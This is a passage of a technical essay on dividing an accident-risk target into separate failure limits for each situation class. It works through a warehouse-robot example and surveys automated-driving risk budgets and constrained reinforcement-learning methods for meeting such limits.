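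Training could easily produce something like the lopsided policy, because the sensors fail near a person in only one run out of 200,000, so the policy gets little practice with such failures. Evaluation might not reveal the problem either. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like most work in the field, estimates the expected cost by averaging over a finite number of test runs. In a million test runs under the warehouse's normal conditions, the sensors would fail near a person about five times, and the lopsided policy would be expected to cause 0.4 collisions after those failures. About two in three such evaluations would record no collision after a sensor failure.

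The choice between the two policies matters because warehouse conditions change and because the policies put different people at risk. If conditions never changed, both policies would cause the same number of collisions.

### When an arrival rate changes

Suppose a new batch of sensors fails ten times as often, so failures near a person rise from 0.1 to 1 a year. The balanced policy now causes 0.005 + 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.019 collisions a year, and the lopsided policy causes 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.08 = 0.082. Neither policy has changed, but both exceed the target, the lopsided one by much more.

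That example favors the balanced policy, and a different change would favor the lopsided one. The table gives collisions per year when each class in turn becomes ten times as common. The last column gives the worst possible result for a policy that originally met the pooled constraint.

| Class that becomes ten times as common | Balanced policy | Lopsided policy | Worst case under the pooled constraint |
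|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps into path | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.1 |
| Load shifts while braking | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.1 |
| Sensors fail near a person | 0.019 | 0.082 | 0.1 |

The lopsided policy does better in two of the three cases. Conditional limits do not make a policy safer than every alternative in every warehouse, but they do put a lower ceiling on the damage from any one change. If class z becomes k times as common, the extra collisions are (k − 1) × λ_z × p_z. Under a conditional limit, λ_z × p_z is at most F_z, so

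new total ≤ F + (k − 1) × F_z

where F is now the original target. Under a pooled constraint, one class could account for the whole target, so the new total could be as high as k × F. The owner of the balanced policy can calculate before installing the robot that a tenfold increase in sensor failures would cause at most 0.019 collisions a year.

The designer should therefore give small shares to the classes whose arrival rates are most likely to rise or are hardest to estimate. Another option is to calculate the limit from the highest plausible rate. If sensor failures might reach one a year, the limit becomes 0.001 / 1, or 1 in 1,000. The class would then stay within its share even after a tenfold rise, but the policy could fail only a tenth as often as the original limit allowed.

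Keeping the two factors separate also makes a problem easier to trace. With 100 robots, the owner would normally expect ten sensor failures near people each year. After the change there would be about 100, and the increase would be obvious within a few months. Collisions across the fleet would rise from one a year to 1.9 with the balanced policy, which could take years to distinguish from bad luck. The owner could also tell that the sensors, not the policy, had deteriorated, and replace them instead of retraining the robots.

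A conditional limit is an average over all the situations in its class. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 cases where somebody steps out happen in an open aisle, where the policy fails one time in a million. The other ten happen at blind corners, where it fails 4 times in 10,000. Together they cause 0.00499 collisions a year, which is just within the share of 0.005. If the owner rearranges the shelves so that 100 of the 1,000 cases happen at blind corners, the figure rises to 0.041, four times the target for the whole robot, even though the arrival rate of the class has not changed.

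The designer can prevent this by making blind corners a separate class. Werling and colleagues similarly recommend dividing a scenario into smaller ones, or using cautious estimates, when a common factor affects several of its probabilities. If the designer divides the old share in proportion to the arrival rates, both new classes keep the limit of 5 in a million, but good results in open aisles can no longer offset bad ones at corners. The designer then has another class to test, and confirming such a low failure rate takes a great many tests.

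### Who chooses the shares

The formula turns a share into a limit, but someone still has to choose the share. Levy and Perl argue that the total is a value judgment, which a public authority should make openly before any testing begins. They compare it to a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents among drivers who obey the limit in return for faster travel. Myers and Saigol also leave the tolerable rates to regulators.

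The obvious neutral rules for dividing the total give very different limits. If the designer divides it in proportion to arrival rates, every class has the same limit, which for the warehouse robot is about 1 in 100,000. A robot with working sensors might meet that limit when somebody steps out, but one without them almost certainly could not. If the designer gives the three classes equal shares, the limits are about 3 in a million, 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 100. Neither rule accounts for what the policy can achieve or how stable the arrival rates are.

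NRC staff made this choice by judgment for station blackouts. Rubin (1988) says in *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* that they aimed to make blackouts a relatively small contributor to total core damage frequency and to keep the level of risk reasonably consistent across plants. The staff then compared the reduction in risk with an estimated cost of $60 million for 100 reactors and concluded that the changes were worth making.

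The choice of shares also affects who bears the risk. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automated vehicle that finds it harder to avoid hitting children than adults. The developers could meet a low limit on deaths by allotting all the permitted deaths to children, which Warg and colleagues say would hardly be acceptable.

Similarly, suppose 45 people work in the warehouse and the robot's sensors fail only in the cold store, where five of them work. The other two dangers affect all 45 equally. Under the balanced policy, each person in the cold store can expect 0.0004 collisions a year, twice as many as a colleague elsewhere. Under the lopsided policy, each can expect about 0.0016, 37 times as many as a colleague elsewhere. The two policies count as equally safe under a pooled constraint.

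Collision counts also ignore severity, which can vary between classes. *When and How Severely* (2026) sorted 4,156 failures of a driving model by situation and severity. About 12 percent of the failures at stop signals were in the two most severe bands, compared with 3 percent in ordinary lane keeping. Warg and colleagues account for severity by setting a separate maximum frequency for each level of harm. Each type of incident then uses up part of the allowance for every level of harm it can cause.

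Separate limits add nothing if developers can choose the shares after seeing the test results. Any policy that meets the pooled constraint will meet some set of conditional limits, because the developer can set each share equal to the number of collisions the policy causes in that class. The lopsided policy, for example, would pass with shares of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.008.

Developers do need some freedom to change the shares. Werling and colleagues provisionally assign part of the total to each hazard at the start of a project, and say that they may have to move it between hazards once they know how well the system performs. This is reasonable when the first shares were guesses. But a developer who wants to move a share should need a better reason than that the policy missed its limit, and should probably have to persuade someone outside the project.

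### What separate limits cost

Every policy that meets all the conditional limits also meets the pooled constraint, but many policies that meet the pooled constraint break at least one of the limits. Separate limits therefore leave fewer policies to choose from, and the best remaining policy earns either the same reward as the best policy under the pooled constraint or less.

The loss depends on how well the shares match the deliveries lost to safety in each class. Suppose that, to avoid 0.001 collisions a year after sensor failures, the robot must drive more slowly whenever people are near, which reduces deliveries by 400 a year. Avoiding the same number of load-shift collisions means braking more gently, which reduces deliveries by 50 a year. If the designer moves 0.001 of the target from load shifts to sensor failures, the robot makes 350 more deliveries a year and the total target stays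 the same. The limits become 3 in 10,000 for load shifts and 2 in 100 for sensor failures.

Each further shift of the target between classes normally saves fewer deliveries. The best division is the one at which a small further reduction in collisions would lose the same number of deliveries in every class. With those shares, the separate limits allow as many deliveries as the pooled constraint.

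The designer may still prefer to stop short of that point. If sensor failures become ten times as frequent, moving 0.001 to them raises the ceiling from 0.019 collisions a year to 0.028. Keeping the lower ceiling means giving up the 350 deliveries, and the owner can decide whether that is worthwhile.

Separate limits can also waste some of the target. If the policy fails only a fifth as often as its limit allows when people step out, it causes 0.001 collisions a year in that class, and the other limits stay just as tight unless someone reassigns the unused 0.004. Training can waste more of the target if it penalizes all violations with a single adjustable weight. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which sets a cost limit for each of several successive episodes, warns that a single weight penalizes the policy too heavily in episodes that already meet their limit. The same problem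 would probably arise with situation classes.

Strict limits for every situation may also restrict the design. Myers and Saigol considered requiring an automated vehicle to perform at least as well as a reference driver in every scenario. They objected that this could force developers to copy how the reference driver makes decisions, whereas a requirement over a set of scenarios would leave them more freedom. The objection is weaker for conditional limits, which cap the proportion of failures in a class without prescribing what the robot should do in any one case, but it becomes stronger as the classes become narrower.

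In some cases no policy can meet the limit. Suppose that a robot that loses its sensors will collide in at least 2 cases out of 100 under any policy, because it cannot stop quickly enough. No amount of training will then meet the original limit of 1 in 100. The designer could give sensor failures a larger share of the accident target, leaving less for the other classes, or the owner could fit better sensors. Halving the rate of sensor failures to 0.05 a year would double the limit to 2 in 100 without using any more of the target.

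## Where is this split already used for automated driving?

BMW used this kind of split to develop the Personal Pilot L3, a traffic-jam system that is already on the road and drives at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3 (L3) on the car industry's scale of automation, the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when alerted. Researchers in Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain have split risk in similar ways, though mostly in worked examples.

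### BMW's four factors

Werling and colleagues set the overall target relative to human drivers. At each level of injury, the car must cause fewer incidents per hour than people do in the same conditions, by a margin the developer chooses. Their example assumes 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of manual driving, a combined rate of 1.5 per 10 million hours.

For each dangerous scenario, the analyst calculates

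injuries per hour = scenario rate × P(hazardous behavior) × P(collision) × P(injury)

The scenario rate is how often the scenario arises per hour of driving, and hazardous behavior is a wrong response by the car, such as failing to brake. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the formula follows one path through an event tree. If the violation is a collision, the conditional failure probability is the product of the two middle factors, the probabilities of hazardous behavior and of collision. Developers can estimate scenario rates from customers' cars, collision probabilities from simulation, and injury probabilities from accident statistics and crash simulations.

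To find out how reliable the car must be, the analyst gives the scenario an injury budget and rearranges the formula:

permitted P(hazardous behavior) = budget / (scenario rate × P(collision) × P(injury))

Developers can then accept the risk, change the product or add a safety requirement. Werling and colleagues give an example of accepting the risk, in which a tree falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that this happens 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacted, always hit the tree and severely injured someone one time in 10, the rate of severe injury would be 6 in 10 billion hours. That is 0.4 percent of the human rate for severe and fatal injuries, so the car needs no special safeguard.

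Changing the product makes sense when no realistic design could meet the limit. Werling and colleagues consider a hypothetical automatic lane-change feature whose permitted failure rate is unrealistically low for the planned sensors, and they advise leaving the feature out. Leaving it out can also tighten the overall target, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the easier conditions that remain.

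Their example of a safety requirement is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane. The car ahead steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to deal with it. Werling and colleagues assume that this happens once every 50 hours, that a car that doesn't react always crashes, and that one crash in 10 is fatal. Without any reaction, the rate would be 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 fatal crashes per hour. They allow this scenario one in a billion hours, a tenth of the human rate for fatal accidents in their example, so

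permitted P(hazardous behavior) = 0.000000001 / 0.002 = 0.0000005

or one failure in 2 million encounters. Testing the whole car that often is impractical, so the design relies on three kinds of sensor and brakes when any two of them detect the danger.

Once they have a design, Werling and colleagues simulate 100,000 encounters instead of multiplying separate averages. Each encounter has its own speed and its own position and angle of the stopped vehicle, because one condition can affect several factors at once. A faster car, for example, detects the obstacle later, needs more distance to stop and hits harder. About 5.6 of the 100,000 encounters cause a severe or fatal injury. At 0.02 encounters per hour, that is about 1.1 such encounters per million hours, so this scenario alone exceeds the human rate for all severe and fatal accidents by a factor of more than seven. They then limit how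 much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane, which brings the risk within the budget.

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, contains a rough version of the split. It sorts each hazard into classes by how often the situation arises, how easily people can avoid the harm and how severe the harm would be. A table then converts the classes into one of four integrity levels, which determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system. The blocked lane is assigned the second lowest level. The figure of one failure in 2 million shapes the design, but it doesn't determine the level. Werling and colleagues point out that the standard allows the same risk from each hazard however many hazards there are, whereas the comparison with human drivers applies to their total risk.

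The published numbers are not BMW's real risk budgets for each scenario. Werling and colleagues warn that they gave up some realism, particularly in the numbers, to make the examples clear. The paper is still good evidence that a carmaker used the method to develop a product and get it approved.

### A minimum time between accidents

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) sets requirements for avoiding pedestrians using the quantitative risk norm of Warg and colleagues, which has a separate limit for each level of harm. The paper measures severity by impact speed and expresses each limit as a minimum average time between impacts. Impacts below 10 km/h may happen at most once per 100,000 hours on average, and the minimum time rises tenfold with each step up in speed.

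They also assume how often a pedestrian appears in the car's path: every 1,000 hours on urban roads with a speed of 50 km/h, every 10,000 hours on urban roads at 70 km/h, and every 10 million hours on highways at 100 km/h. The highest permitted probability of an impact is then

permitted P(impact) = average time between pedestrians / minimum time between impacts

The table applies this formula to three of their road types. "No limit" means that the result is 1 or more.

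| Impact speed | Minimum hours between impacts | Urban, 50 km/h | Urban, 70 km/h | Highway, 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | No limit |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | No limit |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | No limit |
| 30–40 km/h | 100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Krook and colleagues work through a case from an earlier paper by Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, who used simulations to measure how well a collision-avoidance system brakes. On the 70 km/h urban road, a car travelling at 60 km/h has a 5 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian who appears at an impact speed of 10–20 km/h. The average time between such impacts is therefore

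10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 hours

The norm requires 1,000,000 hours, so the car may not drive at 60 km/h there. The chance has to fall to 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1 percent, to meet the norm. The developer can improve the braking system or make the car drive more slowly. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to the car's other driving decisions.

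Krook and colleagues can safely apply the whole norm to every road type because a car is on only one type of road at a time, so if it meets the norm on each, it also meets the norm on average. Myers and Saigol applied a whole tolerable rate to every scenario, which is not safe because scenarios such as cut-ins and blocked lanes can arise in the same hour, so their rates add up.

As with the warehouse robot's sensor failures, the limits are loose where the danger is rare. On the highway, a car could hit one in every 100 pedestrians at more than 40 km/h and still comply. A regulator who found this unacceptable would also need to cap the failure probability.

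Krook and colleagues then divide the permitted probability among the parts of the car that sense, plan and act. They specify what each part must do, such as estimating a pedestrian's position to within a stated error. A computer-checked proof must show that no impact can occur while every part, and the pedestrian, behaves as specified. If the permitted probability is 1 percent, the parts' probabilities of breaking their specifications may add up to no more than 1 percent. This works even if the failures are linked, because the probability that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum. The method is cautious because it counts every broken specification as an impact. Krook and colleagues chose the probabilities for the three parts arbitrarily, and their other figures seem to be illustrative too, since they are round powers of ten.

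### Counting scenarios in driving data

All of these limits depend on the scenario rate, so an error in the count makes them wrong by the same factor. If the true rate is twice the estimate, the permitted failure probability is twice as high as it should be.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) counted scenarios in 63 hours of driving. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times in a car with three radars and a camera. Software labelled what each nearby vehicle was doing, and the researchers identified scenarios by searching for combinations of labels. In a cut-in, for example, a vehicle changes lanes and becomes the one directly ahead.

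| Scenario | Number in 63 hours | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 1,300 | 20.6 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 297 | 4.7 |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.6 |

The two smaller counts each include hundreds of events, so chance alone makes them uncertain by only about 6 percent. The larger concern is that one route and 20 drivers may not represent the roads on which the system will operate. Rare scenarios are even harder to estimate and require records from a large fleet. At a rate of once in 50 hours, BMW's blocked lane would have appeared only about once in this data set.

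Most of the scenarios counted are also harmless. Vehicles ahead slow down 20 times an hour, usually gently, and the dangerous cases are the few in which they brake hard. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore estimated the deceleration that a vehicle ahead would exceed less than once in 100 hours. Their record was shorter than that, so they had to extrapolate. From the same data, the estimate was 5.4 m/s² with one statistical method and 3.4 m/s² with another. The estimate for the most dangerous cases therefore depends heavily on the choice of method.

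De Gelder and Op den Camp wanted to clarify a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". They used the scenario rate to help determine what is foreseeable. To judge what is preventable, they simulated a skilled human driver with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds and a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s². The resulting collision probabilities are for this simulated driver, not an automated system, so they could serve as a standard for a policy to meet.

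### From separate tests to a total risk

Myers and Saigol wanted to turn such rates into an automatic pass or fail. In their 2020 criteria for MUSICC, a British project that built a public database of test scenarios, they proposed an acceptable proportion of failures for each scenario. They also proposed fixed rules, such as never causing a collision when everyone else behaves reasonably, and a car that broke one would fail outright. The proportions apply to outcomes that even a good system cannot always prevent, such as a crash after another driver does something reckless.

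Myers and Saigol showed how hard the strictest proportions would be to check. If the limit is 1 in 10 million, a car exactly at the limit would have a 37 percent chance of passing 10 million tests in a row, so a perfect result would not show that the car was safe enough. At the time, they knew of no real test of an automated vehicle that had used the database.

*Recent advancements in automated vehicle certification*, a paper by European Commission researchers, credits experience from the nuclear sector with helping to shape the new rules for approving automated vehicles. It highlights a safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in service, and virtual testing, but not dividing a risk target among scenarios.

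Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, propose a calculation much closer to the core damage sum. If x stands for the details of a scenario, such as the speeds and distances involved, the total risk is

risk = ∫ exposure(x) × P(crash given x) × consequence(x) dx

taken over every scenario in the conditions for which the system is designed. The integral does the work of the sum in the nuclear formula because speeds and distances vary continuously. Exposure would come from driving data, and the other two factors from simulation. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a European effort to connect separate national and company databases, since no single organization is likely to record enough scenarios to cover all the conditions.

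Op den Camp and de Gelder's formula combines deaths and minor injuries in one figure, whereas the Swedish norm limits each severity separately. A regulator would also have to decide what total is acceptable. European rules require that an automated car be free of "unreasonable risk" and compare it with a competent and careful driver. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that researchers still have to quantify these phrases. Their paper describes a procedure but doesn't apply it to a vehicle.

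### Simulating failures at intersections

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the failure probability in a simulation while keeping the traffic the same. Their simulated car was always in one of eight states, depending on whether it was at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car moves from one state to another, counting any braking of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard. In the simulation, accidents could happen only while the car was braking for a hazard.

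In one set of runs, the car always detected the hazard, but its driving policy sometimes responded wrongly. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in every hazardous state, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, just over a year of nonstop driving, was slightly more than 3 percent. With a rate of 1 in a million, it was well below 1 percent. Popov and colleagues sometimes call these failure rates probabilities, but they are probably rates per hour spent in a hazardous state. This would explain the 3 percent result if the car spent a third of its time, or about 3,000 hours, braking for hazards, because 3,000 × 0.00001 is 0.03.

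Popov and colleagues consider the 3 percent result poor, although it corresponds to about one accident in 300,000 hours, and they give the average for human drivers in Germany as one in 100,000 hours. The comparison overstates the simulated car's safety, though, because the runs assume perfect perception and leave out accidents that no automated car could avoid.

They also conclude that safety is much more sensitive to the driving policy than to perception. When they made the policy perfect and let perception overlook one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was only about 0.1 percent. But they chose both failure figures, and the perception figure is a probability per hazard while the policy figure is a rate, so the results can't establish which part of a real car is more dangerous.

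The model is more useful for comparing the same failure in different places. Missing one hazard in 1,000 causes more serious accidents between intersections than at them, so a developer should first improve perception for fast driving on open stretches. At low speeds, more of these accidents happen at intersections.

### What is learned in these systems

In BMW's blocked-lane design, neural networks track other vehicles from the radar, camera and lidar data. Engineers train the networks on separate data sets to make them less likely to make the same mistake. Simple fixed rules, rather than a learned policy, decide when to brake in an emergency. They check the distance to the obstacle, count how many sensors indicate a need to brake, and override the part of the system that handles ordinary driving if it has not reacted enough. Werling and colleagues treat these rules as working exactly as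 specified, so the uncertainty about the car's response comes mainly from perception and braking.

The planner in the work by Krook and colleagues also follows a fixed rule. It brakes as hard as possible whenever waiting might make it impossible to stop in time. Instead of running a real driving policy, Popov and colleagues assumed a failure rate that covers both the policy and any safety monitor.

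None of these studies measures how often a policy trained by reinforcement learning fails in each kind of situation. Werling and colleagues found that their statistical methods mostly apply whether or not a component is learned, as long as developers test it on data not used in its development. In a design like BMW's, a learned policy could probably take over ordinary driving without meeting the limit of one failure in 2 million by itself, because the fixed rules would still handle the emergency. If the policy also made the emergency decisions, it would have to meet the limit itself.

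## Can a policy be trained to meet a separate failure limit for each situation?

A designer who wants a learned policy to handle emergencies without fixed backup rules like BMW's has to build the conditional limits into training. Existing algorithms can train a policy under several limits at once. It is harder to give the policy enough practice in rare situations and to confirm that it meets limits as small as the warehouse robot's.

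### Average cost and the probability of a violation

Most constrained reinforcement learning limits the average total cost of an episode, whereas a conditional limit caps the proportion of episodes that go wrong. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study a limit on a proportion, called a chance constraint, under which the total cost C of an episode may exceed a threshold d with probability at most δ. In one of their test problems, a policy controls when a battery on a simulated power grid charges and discharges. The cost measures how far the power lines run over capacity, and the total may exceed 0.30 in at most 15 percent of episodes.

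A budget of 0.30 on the average cost would not enforce this. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0.31 in 96 out of 100 episodes and no cost in the other four. Its average cost is 0.298, within the budget, but it exceeds the threshold in 96 percent of episodes.

A much smaller budget does enforce the limit, because of Markov's inequality. For any cost that is never negative,

P(C > d) ≤ E[C] / d

If the cost exceeds d in a fraction q of episodes, those episodes alone add at least q × d to the average. Keeping the average at or below δ × d, here 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, therefore keeps the probability of exceeding d at or below 0.15. This rule also rejects acceptable policies, such as one with a cost of 0.10 in every episode, which stays well below 0.30 but has an average more than twice the 0.045 limit.

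How much reward this wastes depends on the task. On the power grid, Lu and Yi found that the best policy under the Markov rule earned only 0.2 percent less than the best policy under the chance constraint. In an artificial task with a single bad state, the policies their algorithm learned under the Markov rule earned 11 percent less.

For the warehouse robot, the two kinds of limit coincide if an episode costs 1 when it contains a collision and 0 otherwise, so the designer can use standard algorithms without losing anything. But a cost that stays at zero until the crash gives the policy little to learn from. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that training directly on the probability of a violation tended to stall, possibly for this reason. Its experiments used a stand-in cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region and jumps when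 the robot crosses that edge.

### One multiplier for each situation class

Algorithms usually handle a limit by turning it into a penalty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form for a single budget. It uses a weight μ, called a Lagrange multiplier (most papers write it as λ, which already stands for the arrival rate):

min over μ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of J_R(π) − μ × (J_C(π) − d) ]

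The policy maximises its reward minus μ times the amount by which it exceeds the budget. During training, μ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. When training settles, μ is the reward that the policy would gain if the budget were one unit larger.

For several situation classes, the designer replaces the single budget with the conditional limits L_z = F_z / λ_z, where F_z is the class's share of the accident target:

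maximise J_R(π) subject to p_z(π) ≤ L_z for every class z

Each limit gets its own multiplier, so the policy now maximises

J_R(π) − μ₁ × (p₁(π) − L₁) − … − μₙ × (pₙ(π) − Lₙ)

Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of episodes from each class and record the proportion that end in a collision.
2. Adjust the policy to increase its reward minus the penalties, where each class's penalty is its multiplier times its collision proportion.
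3. Raise μ_z if class z is over its limit. Lower it, but not below zero, if the class is under its limit.

The third step needs care because the limits differ so much in size. Suppose the robot fails in 8 percent of sensor failures, against a limit of 1 percent, and in 10 out of a million cases when somebody steps out, against a limit of 5 in a million. The excesses are 0.07 and 0.000005, so a multiplier that grows in proportion to the excess would grow 14,000 times faster for sensor failures. The designer can avoid this by dividing each proportion by its limit. The results are 8 for sensor failures and 2 for somebody stepping out, so both multipliers respond within a reasonable time.

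A pooled constraint is the special case with one multiplier, μ, for every class. The total number of collisions is the sum of λ_z × p_z, so μ penalises failures in class z with a weight of μ × λ_z. The arrival rates therefore fix the relative weights, and a failure probability counts 10,000 times as much when somebody steps out as when the sensors fail. This can produce the lopsided policy. With separate multipliers, the weight on p_z for sensor failures can keep rising until the policy meets the limit for that class.

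The designer can also use the final multipliers to check whether the shares were well chosen. Dividing μ_z by λ_z gives the number of deliveries the robot loses for each collision it avoids in class z. In the warehouse, that was 400,000 for sensor failures and 50,000 for load shifts, so moving some of the target to sensor failures would increase deliveries. A designer who compared the undivided multipliers, 40,000 for sensor failures and 500,000 for load shifts, would wrongly move some of the target to load shifts.

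*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that trains a policy under any number of expected-cost constraints, each with its own threshold. With high probability, every policy the algorithm tries during training meets all of them. The paper calls this "zero constraint violation", but it applies only to expected costs, so individual episodes can still go wrong. The algorithm also has to start from a known policy that meets every threshold with room to spare, such as a cautious rule-based controller. If it has to find that policy first, it violates the constraints by a limited total amount while searching.

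Other researchers let the constraint depend on the context, meaning the conditions in which an episode takes place. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) considers a program that learns which controller to use in each context. Its extended proof has a separate multiplier for each context and bounds the violation in every episode, even if an adversary chooses the contexts. The proof requires every context to have some option, usually a known fallback controller, that stays below the limit by a margin. It caps each multiplier at 1 divided by this margin, so the penalty may have to be very large where even the best option barely meets the limit. The expected cost has the same limit in every context, whereas the warehouse robot's limits differ by a factor of 2,000.

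*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to supply a multiplier for each state. This suits a requirement that the robot never enter an unsafe state, which rules out permitting even a small probability of doing so. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to driving, where traffic density or the aggressiveness of other drivers stays fixed during an episode but changes between episodes. The program forecasts the next value and adjusts its prediction of how much clearance the car will have. This prepares the car for heavy traffic but doesn't set a failure probability for it.

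### Practice in rare situations

The warehouse robot meets about 1,010 dangerous situations a year, and sensor failures near a person account for only 0.1 of them, or about one in 10,000. Suppose every training episode starts with a dangerous situation drawn at these natural rates. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains 4,096 simulated humanoids in parallel on its squatting task. A batch of that many warehouse episodes would contain a sensor failure only about one time in three. The other batches would give the policy no practice with failed sensors and provide no new estimate for updating that class's multiplier. A program that counted an empty class as having no collisions would even lower the multiplier.

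In a simulator, the designer can start a third of the episodes in each class instead. Out of a million episodes, sensor failures would then get about 333,000 rather than 99. The estimate of each p_z needs no correction because it is a proportion within one class, whatever the number of episodes in the others. Averages over all the robot's work, including its reward, do need correcting. Each episode gets the weight

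weight = natural share of its class / share of its class in training

which is 2.97 when somebody steps out, 0.03 for a load shift and 0.0003 for a sensor failure. Without the weights, the robot would learn to make deliveries in a warehouse where a third of all emergencies are sensor failures, and it would probably drive far too cautiously. The designer should also add a group of uneventful runs, since most of the robot's work involves no danger at all.

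Sampling each class equally often helps rare classes at the expense of common ones. A policy exactly at its limits would have about 3,300 collisions in 333,000 sensor failures but only one or two in 333,000 cases of somebody stepping out, the common class. Once the policy is nearly good enough in that class, it has almost no collisions to learn from. More episodes would help, but penalizing near misses would probably help more.

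The weights work only if the simulator can produce every class on demand and the details within each class match reality. If 10 percent of the real cases in a class happen at blind corners but only 1 percent of the simulated ones do, the estimate for that class will be wrong, and weights between classes cannot fix it. If an episode opens with somebody already in the robot's path, the simulator has to set the robot's speed, which in reality depends on the policy. Starting the episode a few seconds earlier lets the policy set the speed.

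Lu and Yi's battery experiment draws the same number of samples for each of 880 combinations of state and action. Extreme electricity demand gets as many samples as normal demand, even though 2 percent of episodes start with extreme demand and 70 percent start with normal demand. The calculation of each policy's failure probability then uses the true frequencies of the starting states and the estimated probability of each change of state.

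Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, focus extra training on situations where the policy's safety is in doubt. They first train a policy for 100,000 episodes and record 1,000 runs. They use these runs to estimate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, and draw a strict and a lenient boundary around the states that seem safe. They then train the policy for another 100,000 episodes from starting points that tend to lead to the doubtful states between the two boundaries.

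| Task | Bounds after first phase | Bounds after targeted practice | Bounds after more ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.11–0.41 | 0.09–0.18 | 0.20–0.45 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 0.21–0.48 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.21–0.43 |

Concentrating the same amount of training on doubtful states helped much more and also increased the average reward. But the method assumes that every starting state is safe, and Prashant and Easwaran suggest removing any that aren't. That would rule out episodes that begin with failed sensors, which the warehouse robot most needs to practice. The bounds also hold in deployment only if the sampled runs resemble real ones, and they describe one overall probability rather than one for each class.

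### From training to a guarantee

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids multipliers. At each update, the algorithm computes the step that ordinary training would take and estimates its effect on safety. If the step passes the safety check, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise, it takes the nearest step that does. The proof shows that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe never exceeds its limit during training by more than the bias in the estimates plus a sampling error. The sampling error shrinks as the number of simulated episodes grows.

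The experiments allowed a violation probability of 0.1 for a humanoid robot and 0.05 for a small drone, each over a 10-second episode. In simulation, the safety-trained policies broke the safety rules much less often than policies from ordinary training and earned similar rewards. The safety-trained policies then worked on the real robots without further training. Ordinary training with a fixed penalty for unsafe behavior did about as well at squatting, but only with the right penalty weight, which varied greatly between tasks.

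For walking, a single limit of 0.1 covers the humanoid's height, its tilt in two directions and its balance over its feet. Training varies the friction of the floor and the pushes the robot receives, but the limit applies to the average over all these conditions. A policy could therefore meet this pooled constraint while falling over on nearly every slippery floor.

The formal guarantee is also weak at these settings. Discounting later steps weakens it slightly in short episodes and greatly in long ones. The humanoid makes 50 decisions a second, so an episode has 500 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. With these values, the proved upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 3, or 30 times the limit of 0.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound provides no guarantee. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are loose and that the experiments do not meet some of the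 conditions for them, so the evidence for safety is the observed violation rate.

Lu and Yi's certificate gives a firmer guarantee for much smaller problems. The calculation gives each episode a balance equal to the threshold d and subtracts the cost of each step. An episode fails if the balance drops below zero. Starting from the last step and working backwards, the program calculates the probability of failure from every combination of state, balance and time by averaging over the possible next states. The probabilities of reaching those states can only be estimated from samples, so at each step the program uses the least favorable probabilities consistent with the samples. The result is an upper bound on the policy's failure probability. The bounds hold for all candidate policies at once, including one the program picks using the data.

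The program accepts a policy only if the upper bound meets the limit with a small safety margin, and otherwise returns "unresolved". In the battery problem, all 60 trials were unresolved with 1,000 samples or fewer for each combination of state and action. With 1,500 samples, 59 of the 60 trials returned a policy, and with 5,000, all 60 found the best one available. All 599 policies the program accepted across all sample sizes met the limit.

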